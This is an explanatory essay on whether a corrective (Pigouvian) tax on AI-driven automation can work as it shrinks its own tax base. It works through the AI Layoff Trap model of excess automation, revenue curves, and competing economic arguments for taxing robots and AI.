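# Can a corrective tax on automation work if it shrinks its own base and part of the revenue is lost?

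## What a corrective tax does, and why its revenue is a separate question

An automation tax would charge firms for each task they shift from workers to machines or AI. Economists have debated versions of this "robot tax" for years, usually as a way to protect jobs or replace the taxes that laid-off workers stop paying. As AI has spread, legislators have taken up related ideas. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists several American proposals, including Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies and a Virginia tax on the electricity that data centres use.

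Those taxes would mainly raise money from the AI industry. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) instead proposes a tax to discourage excessive automation. In its model, competing firms replace more workers than is good for the firms themselves, because laid-off workers spend less and the firm that automates bears only a fraction of the lost sales. The tax on each automated task would equal the loss that the task causes to other firms. Economists call this a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax, after the British economist Arthur Pigou (1877–1959).

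A tax that deters automation leaves less automation to tax, and part of the revenue it does collect goes to administration or to people other than the intended recipients. How much these losses matter depends on what the tax is for. The reasoning is easier to follow first in a case without AI.

### External costs and Pigou's remedy

An external cost is a cost that an activity imposes, without compensation, on people who have no say in it. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou observed that industrialists care about an investment's private net product, which is what it yields to them, and not its social net product, which includes its effects on everyone else. Factory smoke dirties a town's washing, motor cars wear out the roads, and the drink trade adds to the bill for police and prisons. People do too much of these things because they do not pay the whole cost. A better contract between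 buyer and seller would not help, since the injured party is someone else. The state can intervene, and Pigou thought a tax was one of the most obvious ways to do it.

CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, gives an invented example in which banana plantations use a pesticide that pollutes the water where fishermen work. Bananas sell for $400 a ton. An extra ton costs the plantations $200 to grow when output is close to zero, and this cost rises steadily to $400 at 80,000 tons, so they stop there. But the last of those tons also costs the fishermen $275. At 38,000 tons, an extra ton costs the plantations $295 and the fishermen $105, which add up to the $400 price. Beyond that point, each extra ton costs the two groups together more than it sells for.

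So the government charges $105 a ton. The plantations now keep $295 per ton, and they stop at 38,000 of their own accord. Note that the right rate is the harm done by one more ton at the *target* output. A tax of $275, the harm at today's output, would shut the plantations down. (In the automation model each automated task destroys the same amount of spending, so this particular trap does not arise.)

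The tax collects $105 × 38,000, or about $4 million. If the government burned that money, the plantations would still stop at 38,000 tons, because each of them decides whether to produce the next ton by comparing what it costs with what it brings in after tax, and the use of the revenue affects neither amount. A quota of 38,000 tons would lead to the same output but raise no revenue. Requiring the plantations to compensate the fishermen for each ton's damage would also lead to that output, but the fishermen would receive the money.

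CORE Econ's cost figures also imply what other tax rates would do. Each extra dollar of tax removes 400 tons:

| Tax per ton | Tons grown | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 80,000 | $0 |
| $50 | 60,000 | $3.00 million |
| $100 | 40,000 | $4.00 million |
| $105 | 38,000 | $3.99 million |
| $150 | 20,000 | $3.00 million |
| $200 | 0 | $0 |

Revenue is highest at $100, the revenue peak, beyond which a higher rate collects less. The corrective rate lies just past this peak only by coincidence, because revenue doesn't depend on the harm to the fishermen. If the pollution did half the damage, the corrective rate would be lower, but every figure in the table would stay the same. A finance ministry also can't tell from its receipts whether the tax is right, since $50 and $150 both bring in $3 million, even though $50 results in far too many bananas and $150 in too few.

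Before fixed costs, the plantations earn $8 million a year with no policy, $5.8 million under the quota and $1.8 million under the tax. Most of what they lose under the tax is a payment to the treasury, so who gets that money back matters a great deal to the people involved. Any refund has to be independent of output, because returning $105 to each plantation for every ton it grew would cancel the tax and its corrective effect.

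All this assumes that someone knows the harm per ton. Baumol and Oates observed in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (1971) that taxes equal to marginal damage had rarely proved feasible.

Pigou called it a fallacy to argue, as some writers of his day did, that a new railway should compensate the old canals, or that a town should hold back electric lighting until its gas plant wore out. When a better method pushes prices down, the old producers lose, but their customers gain the same amount, so there is no net loss for a tax to correct. The same is true when a firm automates and undercuts its rivals. The case for an automation tax therefore depends on a loss that is not offset by someone else's gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that the spending that laid-off workers cut is such a loss, provided that it does not reappear elsewhere in the economy.

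### One tax, two jobs

Faivre and Cen list the usual purposes of taxes as raising revenue, redistributing income and shaping behaviour. They defend AI taxes partly because these would discourage harm and partly because they would provide "a steady source of revenue" for overseeing AI. Separate taxes could serve these two aims, and a tax on profits might well bring in steady revenue. A single tax on a harmful activity is poorly suited to doing both, because the more firms cut back on that activity, the less there is left to tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, treat it as settled advice that governments should tax external costs, but that such taxes "can raise only limited revenue".

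Existing taxes support this, with some complications. Pigou's examples included the British petrol duty. According to a 2022 European Environment Agency briefing, revenue from petrol taxes fell by 65% in Norway and 44% in Denmark between 2002 and 2019, after inflation. Revenue from Sweden's carbon tax, whose rate the agency describes as the highest in the world, fell by about 17%.

Those falls do not measure success. Norway's emissions from petrol cars dropped by 61% over the same period, but its emissions from all passenger cars dropped by only 14%, in part because many drivers had switched to diesel. A tax base can shrink because people stop doing the harmful thing, or because they do it in a form that the tax doesn't cover. Revenue can also fall because tax rates don't keep up with inflation. In a later indicator with figures for 2024, the European Environment Agency attributes part of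 Europe's decline in environmental tax revenue to governments that went decades without raising their rates to match it.

The erosion can also be slow. The agency cites a projection by Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility for a carbon price on sectors that do not yet pay one, starting at about £100 a tonne and reaching £187 by 2050. In the projection, revenue falls from 1.8% of national income to 0.5%, even though the rate nearly doubles. A government could spend a lot of revenue in the meantime, but it couldn't promise a permanent programme funded by the tax.

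### Two tax bases that shrink for opposite reasons

A tax base is the quantity to which the tax rate applies. For an automation tax, it is the automation that remains after firms have responded to the tax. If *a* is the automation rate, meaning the share of a firm's tasks done by machines or AI instead of workers, and τ is the charge on each automated task, then revenue is τ × *a*, and *a* falls as τ rises. In the simulated economy of *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026), a tax just high enough to stop all automation collects no revenue.

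The shrinking tax base can also mean wages. Payroll and income taxes fall largely on labour, so a firm that replaces a worker usually reduces government revenue. Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a government can raise from labour taxes, as a share of output, falls towards zero as labour's share of income does. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), an American think tank, is unworried. It calculates that labour's share of US income would have to fall from 57% to roughly 52% in a single year before tax revenue fell from the previous year, whereas the average annual decline over the past 73 years has been about 0.1%. Both claims can be true if the economy grows enough, because Korinek and Lockwood measure revenue against the size of the economy and ITIF measures it in dollars.

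More automation reduces revenue from wage taxes and, at a given rate, raises revenue from the automation tax. An automation tax that deters automation therefore shrinks its own base but protects the wage tax base, so low receipts from it don't prove that the treasury is worse off overall.

### Excessive by what measure?

Judging whether firms automate too much requires a standard for the right amount. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mostly use joint profits: automation is excessive if firms would earn more in total by all automating less. This standard counts workers' losses only through their effect on sales. They chose it deliberately because it makes the weakest case for intervening. Their other standard is a weighted sum, μ*W* + (1 − μ)*K*, where *W* is workers' income, *K* is profits and μ is a weight between 0 and 1.

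The choice between them makes a large difference. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative example, the wage for a task is 1 and AI does the task for 0.30, so the firm saves 0.70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the wage from a new job or from transfers and loses the other 0.70. The worker would have spent half of that loss on the industry's goods, so the industry loses 0.35 in sales. The first automated task therefore adds 0.35 to joint profits and takes 0.70 from workers. Further tasks are harder to automate and add less. With seven firms and their value for how quickly the difficulty rises, joint profits are highest when firms automate 35% of tasks, but firms left alone automate 65%.

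If a dollar of workers' income counts for only half as much as a dollar of profit (μ = 1/3), the best automation rate drops to zero. Under the joint-profit standard, the right tax is 0.30 per task, which leaves a third of all tasks automated and taxed. Under the weighted standard, the tax has to be at least 0.65, and it raises no revenue because no tasks are automated. The choice of standard therefore affects how high the tax should be and can also determine whether there is any revenue to rebate.

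Neither standard counts buyers' gain from lower prices, although prices in the model do fall as spending falls. Pigou set that same gain against the losses of old producers. A measure of household welfare would include it, along with who owns the firms and how risky people's incomes are. Bayraktar partly does this. The paper's policy index adds total consumption to the wages of exposed workers, using weights that represent political priorities, and Bayraktar says that the index does not rank outcomes by household welfare. The paper also reports consumption equivalents, the percentage change in consumption that would leave a household as well off in one economy as in another. Those figures compare two settled economies and leave out the years of transition between them, which may matter most to a laid-off worker.

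The quantities that matter for the tax are these:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | automation rate: the share of a firm's tasks that machines or AI do instead of workers |
| τ | automation tax: the charge on each automated task |
| *N* | number of competing firms |
| *s* | labour cost that a firm saves on each automated task |
| ℓ | sales that the whole industry loses for each automated task |
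| *x* = *s* − ℓ/*N* | private gain: what a firm gains from automating its first task, after its own share of the lost sales |
| *e* = ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) | external cost: the lost sales that one automated task imposes on other firms |
| *k* | integration cost: how fast each further task becomes more expensive to automate |
| η | income replacement: the share of a lost wage that a new job or transfers make up |
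| ω | leakage: the share of revenue that disappears before it reaches the intended recipients |

In the example above, *x* is 0.65 and *e* is 0.30.

A firm chooses how much to automate by weighing *x* against the rising cost *k*. The tax rate τ reduces that amount, and the remaining automation, *a*, is the tax base. Revenue is therefore τ*a*, of which (1 − ω)τ*a* is left to pay out after leakage. A rebate rule determines who receives this money and on what condition, and the effect on sales depends on the recipients' marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra dollar that they spend. If the money helps displaced workers into new jobs, η rises, ℓ falls, and the tax needed for the correction falls too.

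## Why firms might automate too much

The case for the tax depends on the external cost *e*, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive from a few assumptions about a single industry. Most objections to the tax are objections to one of these assumptions.

### From one firm's choice to the industry's loss

*N* identical firms make the same product. Each firm has *L* tasks, all done by workers at first. Once AI is available, each firm decides what share *a* of its tasks to automate. A task yields one unit of output whether a worker or AI does it, so automation changes a firm's costs but not its output. A worker costs *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so each automated task saves *s* = *w* − *c*.

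Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task is harder to integrate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set a firm's total integration cost at (*k*/2)*La*², a standard form for adjustment costs, so the next task costs *ka* to integrate. If *k* and the wage are both 1, the first task costs almost nothing to integrate, and a task at the halfway mark costs half a wage.

A displaced worker recovers a share η of the wage and loses the rest, (1 − η)*w*. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on this industry's product. For each automated task, the industry therefore loses sales of

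ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

The firms' owners spend nothing on the product in the basic version.

Everything now depends on who bears that loss. The firms charge the same price and split the industry's revenue equally, so a firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving *s* but bears only ℓ/*N* of the lost sales. It keeps automating until the next task costs as much to integrate as the firm would gain from it:

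*ka* = *s* − ℓ/*N*, so *a* = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

If the firms could commit to a common rate, they would count all of ℓ, because together they bear all of it. Their joint profit is highest at

*a* = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*

The difference between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, or *e*/*k*. (If either formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the rate is 0 or 1.)

In the earlier example (*w* = 1, *c* = 0.30, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3), *s* is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35. With very many firms, each firm's share of the lost sales is close to zero, so if *k* = 1, each automates 70% of its tasks. This is twice the 35% that would maximize their joint profit.

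At 70% automation, a firm saves 0.49 in labour costs for every task it has. Integration costs take 0.245 of this and lower sales take the other 0.245, so the firm makes the same profit as before AI. At 35%, it would have been about 0.06 per task better off, and workers would have lost about 25% of their wage income instead of 49%. Profit is exactly unchanged at 70% only because the lost sales per task, ℓ, happen to be half the saving. If ℓ were slightly larger, every firm would still automate, even though all of them would end up worse off than before AI.

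Knowing all this doesn't help the firms. With seven firms, as before, the two rates are 65% and 35%. The table shows one firm's profit per task, in units of the wage, compared with a world in which nobody automates:

| | Its six rivals automate 35% | Its six rivals automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm automates 35% | +0.061 | −0.029 |
| The firm automates 65% | +0.106 | +0.016 |

The firm earns 0.045 more by choosing 65%, whatever its rivals do. When all seven do so, each earns 0.016 instead of 0.061. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating even though all would do better if everyone cooperated. An agreement to hold back would be hard to enforce, since firms can't easily see how much of a rival's internal work AI does.

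### When the excess disappears

The two-to-one ratio is not a general result. In the June 2026 version of the paper, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add a caveat that it requires integration to be fairly costly (*k* greater than *s*). Keeping the other numbers and varying only *k* shows why:

| Integration cost *k* | Rate that firms choose | Rate with the highest joint profit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
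| 2 | 35% | 17.5% | 17.5 points |
| 1 | 70% | 35% | 35 points |
| 0.7 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 0.5 | 100% | 70% | 30 points |
| 0.35 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

As AI becomes easier to integrate, excess automation first grows and then disappears. In the last row, even a cartel of all the firms would automate everything, so by the joint-profit standard a tax has nothing to correct. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against treating the zero excess as good news, since workers have lost 70% of their wage income by then. If a dollar of wage income counts half as much as a dollar of profit, the best rate is still zero in every row of the table.

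If AI cost nothing to run and *k* fell to 0.3, that standard too would call for automating every task. For such an economy, the authors recommend a tax on profits that funds a basic income, because the remaining problem is who gets the money. Their automation tax is therefore a policy for a transition, in which AI is good enough to displace many workers but not cheap enough to make displacing all of them profitable for firms as a group.

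The excess also depends on how much of their wages displaced workers recover. If they recovered 60% instead of 30%, ℓ would be 0.20 and the best joint rate would rise to 50%, while firms in a market with many competitors would still choose 70%. If they recovered all of their wages, there would be no excess. If AI moved them into better-paid jobs, each firm would ignore the extra sales its rivals gained, so firms would automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this less likely, citing evidence that workers who lost their jobs in past episodes suffered large, lasting earnings losses.

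### Why a monopolist holds back

A monopolist bears all the lost sales itself because it has no rivals. With *N* = 1, ℓ/*N* equals ℓ, so the firm's own choice is (*s* − ℓ)/*k* and the excess is zero. In the example, it would choose to automate 35% of its tasks.

A merger of only some firms would reduce automation less than a merger of all seven. If four merged, the new company would bear four-sevenths of the lost sales and automate 50% of its tasks. The other three would stay at 65% and benefit from the merged company's lower automation.

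This runs against the usual view that competition serves the public, but it is not a case for monopoly. Monopolies do harm mainly by producing less to charge more, and the model rules that out because every firm always makes *L* units. The monopolist's restraint also depends on treating the industry in isolation. A supermarket monopoly would take account of the groceries its former cashiers no longer buy, but not of the haircuts they also give up. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others, so in a real economy even a monopolist would ignore part of the loss.

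They also consider AI that produces more per task than a worker does. Each firm then has another reason to automate, because higher output would win it a larger share of the market. But all the firms do the same, so their shares don't change. Excess automation increases, and so does the tax needed to correct it. The authors concede that their measure of welfare understates how much buyers gain from the lower prices that the extra output brings. Better AI could therefore increase excess automation and still leave people better off overall.

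### Does the lost spending come back?

The standard reply to fears about automation is that the money turns up somewhere else. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* gives the schoolbook version: technology makes goods cheaper, consumers spend what they save on other things, and that spending creates new jobs. (The column still sees a danger that governments and central banks will respond too slowly to short-term disruption.)

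This objection to the model is stronger than it may first appear, because the model's price falls until buyers take everything the firms make. Every dollar of revenue that firms lose is therefore a dollar that buyers save. As with Pigou's canals, such a loss doesn't justify a tax by itself. The missing spending has to cause real waste, such as workers who can't find jobs because too few people are buying.

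In an appendix, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider the possibility that the firms' owners spend the money that workers no longer have. They argue that rich people already own most of what they want, so extra income goes into luxuries, savings and financial assets. To test the model's sensitivity, Bayraktar assumes that a dollar of AI profits capitalised into share values adds only 1.6 cents to consumption. This figure is not an estimate of what happens in the economy.

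Even fairly generous spending by owners would barely change how much firms automate in the model. If owners spent a fifth of their profits on the industry's product, seven firms would behave like 5.8 firms and automate 64% of their tasks instead of 65%.

But someone has to make the luxuries that owners buy. The paper argues that mass-market firms can't easily switch to selling luxuries, because their factories, brands and distribution networks suit the customers they have lost. This is plausible and explains why a discount retailer might suffer, but it doesn't show that the economy as a whole loses, since a yacht builder may gain what the retailer loses.

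When owners save more in a frictionless economy, interest rates fall until businesses and households borrow the money and spend it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that in such an economy the lost demand moves elsewhere and there is no case for a corrective tax. But they argue that two frictions can block this process. Interest rates may already be too close to zero to fall far enough, or displaced workers may be unable to borrow against their future earnings, so that lower rates don't help them.

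These two frictions support different arguments. When interest rates are stuck, spending disappears, and output and employment fall with it. When workers can't borrow but rates are free to fall, total spending can recover while the displaced workers remain in trouble. Their hardship may well be a reason to slow automation, but it has little to do with rivals' lost sales. The paper describes this part of its case as a robustness argument, not a result of the model, which has one period and no interest rate.

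### What a central bank could do

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model the whole economy, including interest rates, investment and slowly adjusting wages. Workers spend everything they earn. Capitalists, who represent the very rich, also value wealth for its own sake and save a growing share of their income as it rises. AI increases *J*, the share of tasks that firms can automate, which lowers workers' share of national income, 1 − *J*.

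The danger follows from simple accounting. Workers buy the share 1 − *J* of everything the economy produces, so capitalists' consumption and business investment have to account for the rest:

output = (capitalists' consumption + investment) / *J*

Suppose *J* rises from 0.40 to 0.44. Output falls by about 9% if capitalists and investing firms spend no more than before, and they would have to spend 10% more to prevent any fall. In Fornaro and Wolf's account, firms that expect weak sales also invest less, which makes the slump worse. Like Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, they conclude that each firm automates to cut its own costs and ignores the sales that other firms lose.

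If the central bank instead cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, AI causes a boom. Investment rises first because firms need new capital to use the technology. In the medium run, workers consume more than before because they receive a smaller share of a much larger output. The same external cost can therefore exist in an economy where automation makes workers better off.

The central bank's power is limited. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages. Since money wages are slow to fall, prices have to rise instead, and the central bank must choose between more inflation and more unemployment. Later, as the investment boom fades, workers' weak spending lowers the interest rate needed for full employment. If that rate falls below zero, the central bank can't cut rates that far, and the economy enters a lasting slump.

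Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes to help the central bank, because these reduce firms' labour costs and support workers' incomes. They don't test an automation tax. Their basic model assumes that firms always automate every task they can, so a small tax wouldn't change firms' decisions. An employment subsidy and an automation tax both make workers cheaper relative to machines, but the subsidy costs the government money.

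Even if the case for the tax depends on interest rates being stuck, there is some reason to levy it before then, because firms can't easily reverse automation. A company that replaces its call centre while rates are at 4% won't rehire the staff when rates reach zero. But levying the tax early means taxing automation to prevent a slump that may never come.

The lost spending could also return as investment in AI. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, doubts that this would replace many of the lost jobs. He cites an estimate that a typical 200-megawatt AI training campus costs about $8.2 billion, and notes that such a site usually employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The US has about $700,000 of fixed assets per worker, so the same money invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. Krugman argues that data centres have so far displaced other investment.

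His comparison leaves out the people who build the data centre and make its equipment, who also earn and spend money, so it doesn't show that total spending falls. It does suggest that investment can recover while displaced workers remain without jobs, which in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's terms means a low η.

There is not yet a wave of layoffs to study, according to Goldman Sachs economists cited in Cameron (2026), *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. They expect a soft form of full employment through 2027, with larger effects from AI in later years. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since in ordinary competitive models a technology that cuts costs should raise profits. They acknowledge that this pattern would require faster displacement than has occurred so far, and they describe their contribution as identifying a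 vulnerability.

### How the claim has changed

The paper's conclusions have become more cautious over successive versions. The March 2026 abstract states that wage adjustments and free entry "cannot eliminate" the excess and "Only a Pigouvian automation tax can". By the summer, the abstract had dropped "only", although the main text still presented the tax as the only full remedy. In the November version, "cannot eliminate" became "need not eliminate".

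Automation may lower wages by putting people out of work, which would make AI less attractive and reduce excess automation. With many firms and *k* = 1, a fall in the wage from 1 to 0.50 would reduce the automation rate from 70% to 20%. The best joint rate would then be 2.5%, so the excess would shrink from 35 percentage points to 17.5. If the wage fell to 0.30, the cost of AI, no firm would automate and there would be no excess.

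The June version already accepts this as a genuine solution by the joint-profit standard. It objects that minimum wages and the cost of living would stop wages from falling so far, and that workers on such wages would be little better off than if they had lost their jobs. Those are good reasons not to rely on falling wages, but they don't prove that falling wages can't remove the excess. It is more accurate to say that falling wages "need not" remove it.

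Free entry is a less promising cure. New firms enter until profits no longer justify the cost of entry, but each firm still bears only a fraction of the lost sales, and that fraction shrinks as more firms enter.

Published responses have mostly accepted the mechanism and argued about what follows from it. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, reads Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's paper as a restatement of Marx's idea that competition forces firms to undermine the system they all depend on. Marx's idea describes the prisoner's dilemma well, but the paper's argument also requires that lost spending is not recovered, and competition alone doesn't ensure that.

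Scott, who advocates universal basic income (an unconditional payment to everyone), calls the paper's core idea "genuinely good" in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* but rejects its verdict on such payments. In the model, a basic income adds the same amount to spending however much firms automate, so it doesn't change what a firm gains from automating one more task. The authors say in the June version that this result applies to the payment as they model it and isn't a judgement on every kind of basic income.

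### Reasons that don't depend on lost sales

Economists have offered several other reasons to tax automation, and these could hold even if all the lost spending came back.

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2025) assumes that displaced workers need time to find new work and can't borrow in the meantime. Automation tends to cost something now and pay off later. A firm that can borrow at 5% will give up a dollar today for anything over $1.05 next year. A displaced worker struggling to pay the rent might refuse even $1.50 next year for a dollar today. Firms base their decisions on the interest rate and ignore how badly these workers need money now, so they automate too fast.

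Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas regard Beraja and Zorzi's work as the closest to their own, but point out that the problem it describes would arise even with a single firm. That problem is therefore a reason to tax automation in concentrated industries too, where Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's own argument gives little reason to do so. The tax would slow automation while workers move to new jobs, and in Beraja and Zorzi's simulations the best pace is considerably slower than the market's. Loans or insurance for displaced workers would address the problem more directly, and if they worked well, there would be less reason for the tax.

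The tax system can also encourage too much automation. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) puts the effective American tax rate at 25.5% on labour and about 5% on software and equipment. Suppose a worker and a machine could each do a task for $100 before tax. If these rates simply add to the cost, the firm pays $125.50 for the worker and $105 for the machine. The firm would still choose the machine if it cost $119 before tax, which would waste $19 of resources.

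The obvious remedy is to tax workers less and capital more. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo treat an automation tax as a substitute when that reform is not possible, and estimate a suitable rate of about 10%. The tax would have to last as long as the bias in the tax code. Its size would depend on the difference between the tax rates on labor and capital, not on the number of competitors or the spending habits of laid-off workers.

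A third group of arguments concerns inequality. Governments can't perfectly compensate the people whom automation harms, partly because an income tax treats a routine worker the same as anyone else with the same income. A tax on robots sacrifices some production, but it supports the wages of workers who compete with robots, which helps them in a way that an income tax can't.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, find that taxing robots is worthwhile as long as today's routine workers are in the labour force, since many of them are too far into their careers to change occupation. The best tax falls to zero as these workers retire, because younger people can choose their work knowing what robots can do.

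In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2023) use evidence on how robots affect wages at different income levels to estimate the best tax at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's price. They also show that the best tax may fall as automation advances, even if inequality is still rising.

These rates are far lower than the one the lost-sales argument implies. In the example with many firms, each automated task reduces other firms' sales by 0.35, while the AI that does the task costs only 0.30. A tax equal to the lost sales would more than double the price of using AI. The comparison is rough, because the example's numbers are illustrative and Costinot and Werning studied industrial robots. But the difference is so large that the size of the tax depends mainly on whether the lost spending returns. If most of it does, the remaining arguments support a modest tax, in some cases a temporary one.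 A tax large enough to halve automation is justified only if the lost spending does not return.

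## How the tax changes the firm's choice and what it then collects

Suppose the lost spending does not come back, so that each automated task really does cost other firms *e* in sales. If the government charges τ for each automated task, a firm keeps automating until the next task costs as much to integrate as the firm gains from it after tax:

*ka* = *x* − τ, so *a* = (*x* − τ)/*k*

If τ is larger than *x*, even the easiest task isn't worth automating, and the rate is zero.

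### The corrective rate

Setting τ equal to *e* brings firms to the rate with the highest joint profit, because

*x* − *e* = (*s* − ℓ/*N*) − (ℓ − ℓ/*N*) = *s* − ℓ

Each firm already bears ℓ/*N* of the lost sales. The tax charges it for the rest, so the firm takes all of ℓ into account, as a cartel of all the firms would.

In the example with many firms, *x* is 0.70, *e* is 0.35 and *k* is 1. A tax of 0.35 cuts automation from 70% of tasks to 35%. If the wage for a task is $50,000 a year, AI does the task for $15,000 and the tax is $17,500. A firm with 1,000 tasks automates 350 instead of 700.

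The integration cost *k* doesn't appear in the corrective rate. It also doesn't matter whether integration costs rise in a straight line, because a firm acting alone and a cartel face the same costs and differ only in how much of the lost sales they count. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that, for an industry with many firms, the government needs to know only the wage, the share of it that displaced workers recover and the share of income that workers spend on the industry's product. They call these "sector-level observables", but that seems too generous a term for the share of wages recovered, which nobody can observe until displaced workers have had time to look for jobs.

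The number of competitors matters too. In an industry with two firms, each already bears half of the lost sales, so the corrective rate is 0.175. A uniform national rate of 0.35 would cut automation there from 52.5% to 17.5%, which is as far below the best rate of 35% as the firms were above it before. A monopolist would stop automating altogether. (Layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others, so the right rates for concentrated industries are probably higher than this, but the model gives no way to say by how much.)

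Firms don't gain from the tax itself. In the example with many firms, lower automation raises each firm's profit before tax by 0.061 per task, but the firm pays 0.1225 in tax, leaving it 0.061 worse off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that firms get the full benefit of lower automation if the government returns the money to them in equal payments that don't depend on how much each one automates. If the government instead gave the money to workers unconditionally, and they spent half of it on the industry's product, firms would break even.

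### Why a profit tax leaves the choice unchanged

Governments already tax profits, which would be simpler than counting automated tasks. But suppose the profit tax is 25%. A task that would have added $100 to the firm's profit now adds $75, and a task that would have cost it $100 now costs it $75. Every task that was worth automating before the tax is still worth automating. In symbols, a firm that keeps the share 1 − *t* of its profit chooses *a* so that

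(1 − *t*)(*x* − *ka*) = 0

and the solution is *a* = *x*/*k* for any *t* below 1.

This result holds only if firms can deduct the full cost of AI and of integrating it, as they do wages. Real tax codes treat these costs differently from wages, so changing a real profit tax could shift automation in either direction. The result also depends on how the government uses the revenue. If it pays the money directly to workers who spend part of it on the industry's product, a fall in sales reduces profits and therefore these payments, which reduces sales further. Each firm therefore loses slightly more when it automates. In the seven-firm example, a 25% profit tax spent this way would lower the automation rate from 65% to about 64.4%.

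### How accurate the rate has to be

Nobody will know *e* exactly, but a moderate error does little damage. At the best automation rate, one more task brings firms as a group exactly as much as it costs them. The first task beyond that point therefore loses them almost nothing, and each further task loses them a little more than the one before. Doubling the number of excess tasks also doubles the average loss on each, so the total loss is four times as large. Per task that the firm has, it is

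(τ − *e*)²/(2*k*)

With no tax, the loss is *e*²/(2*k*), or 0.061 in the example. A tax 20% too high or too low removes 96% of this loss, and a tax off by 50% removes 75%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that even an imprecise tax is well worth having.

That is true of errors in measuring a harm that exists, but a tax of more than twice *e* does more damage than no tax. The main doubt about *e* is whether it is anywhere near 0.35. If most of the lost spending returned and *e* were only 0.05, a tax of 0.35 would cause 36 times the loss it was meant to prevent.

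Suppose a government thinks that *e* is equally likely to be 0.35 or zero. A tax of 0.35 gains 0.061 in the first case and loses 0.061 in the second, so its average gain is zero. A tax of 0.175 gains 0.046 in the first case and loses only 0.015 in the second. With a squared loss, the best rate is the average of the possible values of *e*, weighted by their probabilities. Doubt about the mechanism is therefore a reason for a lower tax, and it rules out a tax only for someone nearly certain that the spending returns.

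### The revenue curve

For each task that a firm has, automated or not, the tax collects

τ*a* = τ(*x* − τ)/*k*

Revenue is zero when there is no tax and again when τ reaches *x* and automation stops. It is highest at τ = *x*/2, where it equals *x*²/(4*k*).

A forecaster who assumed that firms would go on automating as before would predict τ*x*/*k*. The shortfall is τ²/*k*, which is the share τ/*x* of the forecast. This is also the share of automation that the tax prevents, so a tax that halves automation collects half of what such a forecaster expects. The table gives the figures for the example with many firms, per task and in units of the wage:

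| Tax | Automation | Forecast with no response | Actual revenue | Share of the loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.175 | 52.5% | 0.1225 | 0.092 | 75% |
| 0.28 | 42% | 0.196 | 0.118 | 96% |
| 0.35 | 35% | 0.245 | 0.1225 | 100% |
| 0.42 | 28% | 0.294 | 0.118 | 96% |
| 0.525 | 17.5% | 0.368 | 0.092 | 75% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0.490 | 0 | 0% |

At the corrective rate, the firm with 1,000 tasks pays about $6.1 million a year. The forecast would have been $12.25 million.

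Here, the corrective rate is also the rate that raises the most revenue, because the lost sales per task are exactly half of the cost saving. A finance ministry seeking only to maximize revenue would therefore happen to choose the corrective rate. The two rates differ when the numbers change. With seven firms, for example, the corrective rate is 0.30, while revenue peaks at a rate of 0.325.

If displaced workers recovered 60% of their wages instead of 30%, *e* would be 0.20. The corrective tax would leave half of all tasks automated and collect 0.10. Revenue would still peak at a tax of 0.35, so the ministry could collect more by raising the tax above the corrective rate. But a tax of 0.35 would remove only 44% of the loss from excess automation, because it would also prevent worthwhile automation.

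If displaced workers recovered nothing, *e* would be 0.50. The corrective tax would leave 20% of tasks automated and again collect 0.10. In this case, the ministry could collect more by cutting the tax to 0.35. The cut would do less damage, because the lower rate would still remove 91% of the loss. A government that wants revenue should therefore worry more about setting the tax too high when the harm is small than about setting it too low when the harm is large.

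### How far to trust the halving

The straight-line response comes from the assumption that each further task is harder to integrate by the same amount. If most tasks are instead easy to integrate and the last few are very hard, the cost of integrating the next task might rise with the cube of *a*. The corrective rate is then still 0.35, but it cuts automation from 89% of tasks to 70%. Revenue falls short of the forecast by 21% instead of 50%, and the rate that raises the most revenue moves up to 0.525. A government can therefore set the corrective rate without knowing much about integration costs, but it needs to know more about them to forecast revenue.

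The tax's effect also depends on whether it arrives before or after the firm automates, because firms can't easily reverse automation. A firm that automated 70% of its tasks before the tax has already paid to integrate them. AI now costs it 0.30 a task plus 0.35 in tax, which is still less than the wage of 1, so it keeps them all automated. The government collects the full 0.245, matching the forecast that ignored any response by the firm. But the tax does not correct the firm's choice, at least until the firm has to replace those systems.

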